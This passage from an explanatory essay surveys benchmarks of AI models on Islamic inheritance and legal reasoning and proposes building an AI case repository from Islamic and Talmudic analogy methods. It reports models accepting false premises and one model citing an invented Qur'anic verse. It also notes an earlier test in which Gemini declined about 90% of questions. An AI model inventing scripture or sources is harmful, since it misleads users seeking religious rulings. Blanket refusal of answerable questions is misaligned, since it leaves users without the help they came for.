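On the tasks that required reasoning, Elmahjub and colleagues graded only the final answer, because they had no reference steps to compare the reasoning with. Answers about a cause had to state the cause, so a model could not score well by guessing "lawful" or "unlawful". But a model that reproduced the cause from a book would get the same mark as one that had worked it out. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing texts that are less common online. They did not ask models to list rival causes, explain why those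 fail or answer an objection, which is most of what a jurist must do in a disputation.

The models were much worse at recalling what a text contains. No model got more than 56% right when asked to list the conditions a jurist sets for a contract or a similar act. None got more than 47% when asked whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion and, if so, whose. The researchers conclude that models can explain broad legal principles but often invent precise details they don't know. This weakness matters for qiyas too, because the argument fails if the jurist gets the ruling in the source case wrong.

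GPT-5's overall score of 67.65%, the highest, is a plain average of the 13 task scores, so the 12 questions about new facts together count as much as the 267 that ask whether a named book discusses a certain concept.

### Questions with a false premise

Fifty-one of the 718 questions contain a deliberate mistake. One asks for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa set for an advance purchase, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later, but the text has only six. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, listed eight, including some that are not in the text.

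Models differed greatly in how often they accepted such mistakes. When given sample answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the 51 and GPT-5 accepted nine, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 44. The samples did not lower the average acceptance rate, which was 37% without them and 41% with them.

A debater trained in jadal would recognize this skill, because denying a premise is one of the basic objections. But 45 of the 51 mistakes are about the school, author or date of a book, and only six are about legal conditions. A model that knows who wrote the *Mabsut* might still accept a false cause from a user who states it confidently. Models that accepted more false premises also had lower overall scores, with a reported correlation of −0.87, partly because the task scores include the false-premise questions.

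The models hardly ever declined to answer, even the most cautious doing so less than 4% of the time, although the best scored only about two-thirds overall. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), an earlier test of answers specific to each school of law, treated knowing when not to answer as a separate skill. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the most correct answers in that test, 46% in English and 28% in Arabic, while Gemini declined about 90% of the questions and got only 1% wrong. Neither model would satisfy someone who needs a ruling, but a person whose question Gemini declined would at least go to a scholar.

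### Inheritance is easier

Models did far better in a test on Islamic inheritance. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with six options. OpenAI's o3 got 93.4% right and Gemini 2.5 got 90.6%. GPT-4.5 got 74.0%, and the other four, including three focused on Arabic, got less than half.

Inheritance law is complicated, but most of it is calculation from fixed rules. Suppose that a man leaves a father, a mother, a wife and four daughters. The parents are entitled to a sixth each, the wife to an eighth and the daughters together to two-thirds:

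1/6 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 2/3 = 4/24 + 4/24 + 3/24 + 16/24 = 27/24

This is more than the whole estate, so the law reduces all the shares in proportion by dividing the estate into 27 parts instead of 24. The wife gets 3/27, or one-ninth. To solve this, a model has to apply the shares and the rule for reducing them, but it doesn't have to work out why a wife's share is an eighth or whether the reason applies to anyone else.

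The difference between strong and weak models was wider on harder questions. ALLaM, one of the Arabic models, fell from 58.0% on beginner questions to 27.8% on advanced ones, while o3 fell only from 94.4% to 92.4%. Some weaker models supported their answers with verses that do not exist in the Qur'an. One, from Meta, cited an invented verse about a quarter share and gave a chapter and verse number for it.

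Since the rules are fixed, a separate calculator can also do the arithmetic. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about Islam that includes one. The calculator's results matched the divisions in published fatwas in 802 of 883 cases (90.8%), although a second check with a different setup put the figure at 84.5%. For other legal questions, the system searches a library of texts and instructs a language model to rank the sources in the standard order, from the Qur'an down to analogy in fourth place, but this ranking doesn't provide a method for finding a cause.

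### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced the models in these tests with much stronger ones. Nobody seems to have published scores for the current models on identifying causes or applying analogies in Islamic law, so the figures above are best read as results from late 2025.

Newer tests of general knowledge suggest that the gaps in recall are closing. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) has multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, reports about the Prophet, and law. Some of the legal questions ask for a particular school's ruling, and others require the model to combine several facts. Among the first 26 models tested, average scores on the three subjects ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest. Choosing one of four options is easier than writing out a list of conditions, so this score is not directly comparable with those in IslamicLegalBench.

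The test also includes 800 questions on which all four options are correct, each for a different school. These show which school a model favors when the question doesn't specify one, and *IslamicMMLU* found that this varies by model. A user who asks why the Prophet forbade the unequal exchange of wheat could therefore get the Hanafi cause from one model and the Shafi'i cause from another, without learning that jurists disagree.

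Test designers have also begun to examine the steps of an argument. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark published in August, compares earlier benchmarks and describes one of them, MAWARITH, as requiring structured chains of reasoning about inheritance. Steps are easier to grade in inheritance than in qiyas because each calculation has a correct next step, whereas a jurist looking for a cause can reasonably start from several places.

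### Tests on Jewish law

Tests on Jewish law are scarcer and less formal. *LLM Semicha, Part I*, a blog post, describes giving three models an examination that Israel's Chief Rabbinate uses to ordain rabbis. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.5, DeepSeek R1 and a small OpenAI reasoning model, all long out of date. The questions and answers were publicly available, and two of the models could search the internet, so a correct response might have come from the published answers.

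Other projects have different aims. *Esperimenti sull'uso dei LLM per la traduzione del Talmud babilonese* reports an experiment in using language models to help translate the Talmud into Italian. In July 2026, ICJS, an institute in Baltimore for Islamic, Christian and Jewish studies, announced that it was developing a test of how models answer questions about the three religions (ICJS, 2026). The test is meant to improve interfaith understanding, not to measure legal reasoning.

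The canopy discussion would make a good test of whether a model can find an operative feature, because it alternates between inferences and refutations and the Talmud records what the rabbis thought of each. The passage is probably in a model's training data, so a tester would have to replace its acts and laws with invented ones that keep the same pattern of yes and no. The tester would show the model one row at a time and have it mark the blank cell "yes", "no" or still open. Some tables could be like the one about fringes on doorposts, where the pattern is right but the laws have nothing to do with each other. Unlike a competent student of the Talmud, a program that followed the matrix model would fail on those tables.

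## What could these methods give an AI case repository?

A program can work through a table of cases, but people must first decide which cases and features belong in it. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving that job to experts and members of the public. The collection would contain situations and judgments on how an AI system should respond to each, and would supplement written principles. A principle such as "be harmless" is hard to apply to a particular request, and people with different values may apply it differently.

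### How the proposal works

Feng and colleagues developed their process on questions about law:

1. They collected 33 seed cases, which are questions that someone might put to an AI system. Many came from a Reddit forum for legal advice.
2. They held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed which features of a question affect how an AI system should answer it. The researchers call these features "key dimensions".
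3. They had a language model write new versions of a seed case that differ along one dimension.
4. They designed a task in which members of the public rate possible responses to each case and correct cases that make no sense.

In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company sells users' data and asks what legal strategy to follow. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, whether children play, what data it collects, what its terms of service are, and whether its advertisers collect data too. The language model turned the last question into three new cases, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company.

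Raters see five kinds of response: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice, and a follow-up question. They score each from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to harm them or someone else who asks the same question.

A finished entry consists of a case and a judgment about which responses are appropriate. When given a new case, an AI system would look up related entries. The project's page at the University of Washington leaves for later work how to choose the stored cases and how to turn their judgments into an answer. A jurist who uses qiyas has much the same problems.

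### The legal ideas behind it

Feng and colleagues drew on American case law and on casuistry, a Western tradition of moral reasoning from particular cases. Their experts worked or studied in the United States and Britain. Feng and colleagues write that case law belongs mainly to Western legal systems, and recommend that future workshops include experts in non-Western ones. The recommendation is good, but the reason is only partly right. Although binding court judgments are mainly a common-law institution, Hallaq describes Islamic law as largely case law, and rabbis have reasoned from cases since the Talmud.

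Legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2024) argues in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* that AI developers can learn from how law deals with vague rules and conflicting values. A democratic authority states a general rule, and decisions in particular cases gradually settle what it requires. People can then agree on what the rule means in practice while still disagreeing about values.

Caputo's 2025 article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* pairs two legal theories with two ways of guiding AI. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should interpret the law through the principles that best justify it. Caputo connects this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. Cass Sunstein focuses on analogies between cases and on "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same result without agreeing on the theory behind it. The Muslim schools that forbid exchanging unequal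 amounts of rice have this kind of agreement, since they give three different reasons for the same rule. Caputo connects Sunstein's account with case-based methods such as the repository.

Caputo considers only precedent in common-law systems, where earlier decisions have some binding force. A footnote mentions a civil-law doctrine, *jurisprudence constante*, under which a long series of similar decisions has an authority that a single decision lacks. This doctrine is closer to how a Muslim school settles on an opinion, or how rabbis defer to accumulated rulings. It may also suit a repository better, because one judgment by a small group of raters could easily be a fluke.

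### Can a system learn from examples alone?

A repository would not need to state operative features if an AI system could learn everything it needs from the judgments alone. In *Torah Study*, Abraham compares the Talmud's method with a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. After enough examples, the network can answer a new case, but nobody can find the rule inside it.

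The comparison fits Abraham's view that the Talmudic tradition distrusts general rules. He points out that even the Mishnah's rule about damage by "your property" is only approximate, since someone looking after another person's ox is also liable. He admits that teaching by rules and teaching by examples both have drawbacks. Rules fail in some cases, while examples leave a student unsure which rule they express, and one person's common sense may differ from another's. The Talmudic tradition accepts the drawbacks of examples and relies on apprenticeship with scholars to correct mistakes.

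In another lecture, *A Look at Torah and Torah Study*, Abraham suggests that if some human thinking has no hidden rules behind it, AI may never be able to imitate it. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison, because if a neural network can learn from examples without a stated rule, the lack of rules in human thinking is no reason to expect a network to fail.

The comparison also leaves out the arguments. As Abraham says in the same lecture, the Talmud analyzes its cases as well as deciding them, which shows students how to treat a case. Today's language models also learn from arguments, which are common in their training text, but a repository of ratings would add only verdicts.

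Islamic and Talmudic practice suggests several ways to add the arguments. These are extrapolations from the two traditions and are not part of Feng and colleagues' proposal.

### Recording the feature behind a verdict

A rating shows what people thought of a response but not why. Suppose most raters want an assistant to refuse to give the game company specific advice. They may think privacy law varies too much from state to state, or that children's data is too sensitive. If a company with only adult players in a single state later asks for advice, the assistant would not know whether to refuse. People made a similar mistake with Rav's ruling about the spades.

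A repository could therefore record the operative feature of each case and how anyone knows it. The jurists' ranking of evidence suggests a scale:

- The raters gave the feature as their reason and agreed on it.
- The researchers inferred it by ruling out the alternatives.
- Nobody identified a feature, and the case merely resembles others.

If each entry recorded the feature its ruling depends on, a system could choose stored cases by shared feature instead of similar wording. An entry without an established feature would settle only its own case, and the system would not compare new cases to it, much as the baraita in Bava Batra lets a student act on a ruling but not extend it.

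People can be wrong about their own reasons, so a reason given by a rater is weaker evidence than a reason stated in scripture was for a jurist. Researchers can check a rater's reason by changing the case and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Choosing variations that separate rival features

Feng and colleagues use variations to make cases clearer and to cover more situations. The jurists' tests suggest choosing variations that help decide which feature of a case matters. In the earlier wine example, vinegar and date wine each ruled out possible causes, but a second bottle of the same wine would have ruled out none.

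Here a repository has an advantage over the jurists, who could not obtain a revealed ruling on a drink that intoxicates but has no smell. The builders of a repository can write that case and ask people to judge it.

Changing one detail of a case at a time may not reveal every fact that affects the ruling. Under the rule about purification with dust, a person may use dust if he has no water or if he has a valid excuse. When both are true, the ruling changes only if both facts change, because either one is enough to permit dust. A researcher who changed each fact separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Feng and colleagues' procedure varies one dimension of a starting case, so the repository's builders would have to apply it again to the resulting cases to find alternative causes like these.

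The Talmud also offers a precedent for deliberately artificial cases. A Mishnah says that a husband can divorce his wife by putting the bill of divorce in her sleeping slave's hand, and the Talmud adds that the slave must be tied up. Abraham compares this to a physics experiment without friction. On his reading, the Mishnah teaches that a slave legally counts as his owner's courtyard, where she can acquire things. Tying him up removes the separate problem that a moving courtyard cannot acquire anything for her.

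A repository could use similarly artificial cases to isolate a feature. But people may have no firm opinion about a strange case, and Feng and colleagues note that such cases may make weak precedents.

### Keeping objections and answers

The workshop experts already comment on one another's proposals, and the project keeps quotations from them, but a finished entry contains only the case and the judgment. If it also contained the objections and replies, a later builder could see whether anyone had considered a particular counterexample, and whether the reply changed the verdict, narrowed the feature or identified an exception.

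Al-Ghazali's rule that an objector must show that a difference matters would help keep these records short. The rule would be more useful still if language models wrote the objections, because a model can list almost endless differences between any two cases.

Both of the Mishnah's reasons for recording minority opinions also apply to an AI case repository. A later group might find the minority's argument better, and people who meet a rejected argument again can recognize it. Dates would be useful too, because people change their minds. *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* (Fazal, 2026) describes a twentieth-century South Asian mufti (a jurist who answers legal questions) who first held that using a loudspeaker invalidated prayer. He later allowed loudspeakers but discouraged them, and explained why he had changed his ruling. Readers who found only the first ruling would get his final view wrong,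 and they would not know what had persuaded him if they found only the second.

### Separating the trigger from the purpose

An AI system often cannot observe whether the concern behind a rule is present in a case. For example, it can read that a user is 15 but may be unable to tell whether she is mature enough for certain advice. An entry could therefore state a trigger the system can check and, separately, the purpose the trigger serves.

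The builders would also have to decide who may appeal to the purpose. A user who argues that the usual danger does not apply to him is making the same argument Solomon made about his many wives. The system could follow the trigger in conversation, and the builders could use the purpose when they revise the entry. This would sometimes give a bad result, as a fixed trigger does for the exhausted laborer. The builders could then add an exception, but they would have to identify the difference that justifies it, as Ibn Taymiyya required of jurists who departed from a qiyas.

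A fixed trigger, such as travel in the earlier example, will sometimes give the wrong result. Whether it is still worth using depends on how often the system would misjudge the rule's purpose, which in that example concerned hardship. As models improve, it should make sense to let them judge the purpose directly more often, except when users have a reason to mislead them.

### An illustration: the flatmate's letter

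The schools' dispute over the six goods suggests that a repository could also store the different features on which several communities base the same verdict. The following entry illustrates this with an invented request and two invented communities.

A user finds a letter in Polish that his flatmate has left open on the kitchen table. He uploads a photograph of it and asks an AI assistant to translate it. The letter is from the flatmate's sister and describes her illness. Both communities think the assistant should decline and suggest that the user ask his flatmate.

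They also agree that the Polish and the kitchen table do not matter. But Community A thinks the assistant should decline because the flatmate has not given permission, and Community B because the letter reveals someone's private troubles. Since the original case has both features, a community's answer to it cannot show which one that community relies on. The builders therefore ask about three variations.

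| Version | Permission from the flatmate | Reveals private troubles | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original letter | no | yes | decline | decline |
| The letter contains only a recipe. | no | no | decline | translate |
| The flatmate has invited the user to read it. | yes | yes | translate | decline |
| It is a recipe, and the flatmate has invited him to read it. | yes | no | translate | translate |

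An average score would hide the disagreement. Suppose ten people from each community rate a translation of the recipe when the user has no permission. Everyone in Community A gives it 1 and everyone in Community B gives it 5, so the average is 3. Twenty people with no opinion could produce the same average. A builder who saw only the average might discard the case as a weak precedent, even though the ratings split exactly by community.

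The rest of the entry might look like this:

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Operative feature | The flatmate has not given permission. | The letter reveals someone's private troubles. |
| Evidence | Raters gave this reason, and the variations support it. | Researchers inferred it from the variations. |
| Purpose | People should control who reads their letters. | People should be safe from gossip. |
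| Objection | The assistant may translate an invitation that the flatmate has pinned to the fridge. | The assistant should translate a letter in which the sister asks for an ambulance. |
| Answer | Pinning it up gives permission. | The danger to her life overrides the rule. |

These answers follow two patterns in al-Ghazali's manual. Community A denies that the invitation has the feature, and Community B treats the emergency as an obstacle to the usual ruling. Community B should also show that danger to life overrides privacy in other cases. Otherwise, it could dismiss any counterexample in the same way.

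Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize a group chat in which a friend discusses her divorce. The user belongs to the group, so he already has permission to read the messages, and under Community A's feature the assistant may summarize them. Community B must first decide whether a summary "reveals" anything to someone who can already read the chat, a step Muslim jurists would call verification. Recording the feature helps the community identify this question, though the community still has to answer it.

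The assistant also needs guidance on whose judgments to follow. According to the University of Washington page, a private system could follow the judgments of a particular community, and a public system could follow those of a representative group. If a public system serves both communities, it could look for a response that both accept. In the recipe case, it could suggest asking the flatmate. Community B may find this unnecessary but probably wouldn't think it wrong.

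In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham meets the same problem in a 2021 exchange about training a neural network on Jewish legal rulings. He replies that he does not know which answers the trainers would count as correct, because authorities disagree about so much. He thinks a network might reproduce the rulings of one authority. This would give consistent answers but leave out other authorities' rulings. Elmahjub and colleagues similarly fear that collections of fatwas (muftis' answers to legal questions) from a single source could create a "legal monoculture".

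### What raters lack

In a repository, unlike in qiyas, the ruling in the source case is uncertain. Raters may misunderstand a question or judge two similar cases inconsistently. A jurist looks for the feature that explains why two revealed rulings seem to conflict, but there may be no such feature when two ratings conflict. Therefore, Alexander's objection that arguing from past decisions can repeat their mistakes applies here.

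The University of Washington project relies on democratic legitimacy instead. People may accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair and represented their views. That seems enough for a ruling on how an assistant should treat a flatmate's letter, which claims much less than a ruling on what God commands. The builders can also correct a bad source case, which a jurist is not allowed to do. But a small community could lose every vote, and its members might reasonably ask why taking part should make the results acceptable.

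Suitability is harder to transfer, because a repository for several cultures has no agreed list of purposes like al-Ghazali's five interests. Its builders could take purposes from the written principles that the cases supplement, but they turned to cases partly because those principles were too vague. They could instead record each community's purposes and use suitability only within that community. Community A could then use suitability to refine its own rule, but this wouldn't show whether A or B is right.

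Both traditions also leave comparison to trained people, whereas in the repository crowd workers stand in for the public. The public could give verdicts while trained people propose features and argue about them, but this would give the trained people considerable power. Fazal, following the scholar Mohammed Ghaly, describes a similar shift in medical ethics. Muftis consulted scientists to understand new treatments, but the scientists also began to influence what the rulings should be, and Ghaly calls them "co-muftis". Language models could do some of the trained people's work, but so far they have mostly been tested on explaining known causes, not on finding and defending new ones.

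Finally, the methods may lose something outside their religious setting. A Muslim jurist looks for a cause because he believes that God attached one to the ruling, while a pattern in raters' answers may reflect only habit. Fazal argues for recovering fatwas as ethical reasoning in a particular historical setting rather than treating them as codified rulings. Storing a fatwa in a repository without the questioner's circumstances would mean treating it as a codified ruling.

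Some people within the traditions have nevertheless thought such methods apply more widely. *Logical Model for Talmudical Hermeneutics* (Abraham, Gabbay and Schild, 2018) presents its model as a general account of non-deductive reasoning, including in science. Even Saadia allowed qiyas for rational laws, and the rule about a flatmate's letter would probably be one. This is a good argument for borrowing the tests, but a repository should not claim the jurists' authority. If it called its inferences qiyas, users might think Muslim scholars had approved them.

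### What religious authorities say about machine rulings

Religious authorities have mostly discussed a more direct use of AI, asking a chatbot for a ruling. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI by default, subject to six conditions such as a lawful purpose and transparency, but does not mention fatwas by machines.

Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, forbids Muslims to rely on AI for a fatwa. It reasons that the answers may be wrong and are not based on a sound method, and that no current application can match a mufti's ability to consider time, place and circumstances. It also requires a mufti to be a legally accountable Muslim, among other conditions.

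In another context, the same fatwa cites the maxim that a ruling depends on whether its effective cause is present. If the only cause of the ban were that AI gives poor answers, the ban would lapse once AI became good enough. AI systems have improved greatly since Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta issued the Arabic original in September 2025. But a ruling can have more than one cause, as al-Ghazali showed with the example of stolen water, and an AI that made no mistakes would still not be a legally accountable Muslim.

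Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, who heads Dar Al-Ifta, also gives reasons of both kinds. In *Resolving Family Issues*, he warns that an AI answer may rely on "an inappropriate analogy" or combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion that no scholar would accept. He adds that AI does not bear a mufti's responsibility. But he approves of using it to find sources, compare opinions and prepare a question for a scholar. In Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, he even speaks of integrating AI into the practice of issuing fatwas.

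Other authorities emphasize one kind of reason. In September 2023, Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organization, decided that people may ask AI about religion but may not follow its answers as guidance, according to the news agency ANTARA. ANTARA's *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis* reports the reason, which is that nobody can yet guarantee that the answers are correct. Someone quoted in *AI Authority and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, a paper on the website of MUIS, Singapore's Islamic council, worries instead about intention, saying that people who hear the call to prayer through a loudspeaker can trust that the person behind it has the right intention, but that AI gives no such assurance.

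Some institutions have experimented anyway. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that Dubai set up a "Virtual Ifta'" program in 2019 and ended it within two years, and that Iran's Qom Seminary partners with an AI research center.

Jewish opinions also differ. Nevins, in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes a paper that Conservative Judaism's law committee approved in 2019. The paper concludes that machines may help with momentous decisions but that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. In Ynetnews' *Kosher cheeseburgers and autonomous cars on Shabbat*, Hecht, an interviewee who answers halakhic questions, values divine assistance in giving rulings but expects AI to issue rulings soon and thinks rabbis will be unable to compete.

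A repository entry could reflect this range of views. For now, an assistant asked for a fatwa could explain each school's position and refer the user to a scholar. Nahdlatul Ulama and ‘Ayyad would probably both accept that response. A useful variation would be a system that answers as accurately as the best muftis. Nahdlatul Ulama's stated reason for objecting would no longer apply, so it might let people follow the answers. ‘Ayyad could still object that nobody was accountable for them.
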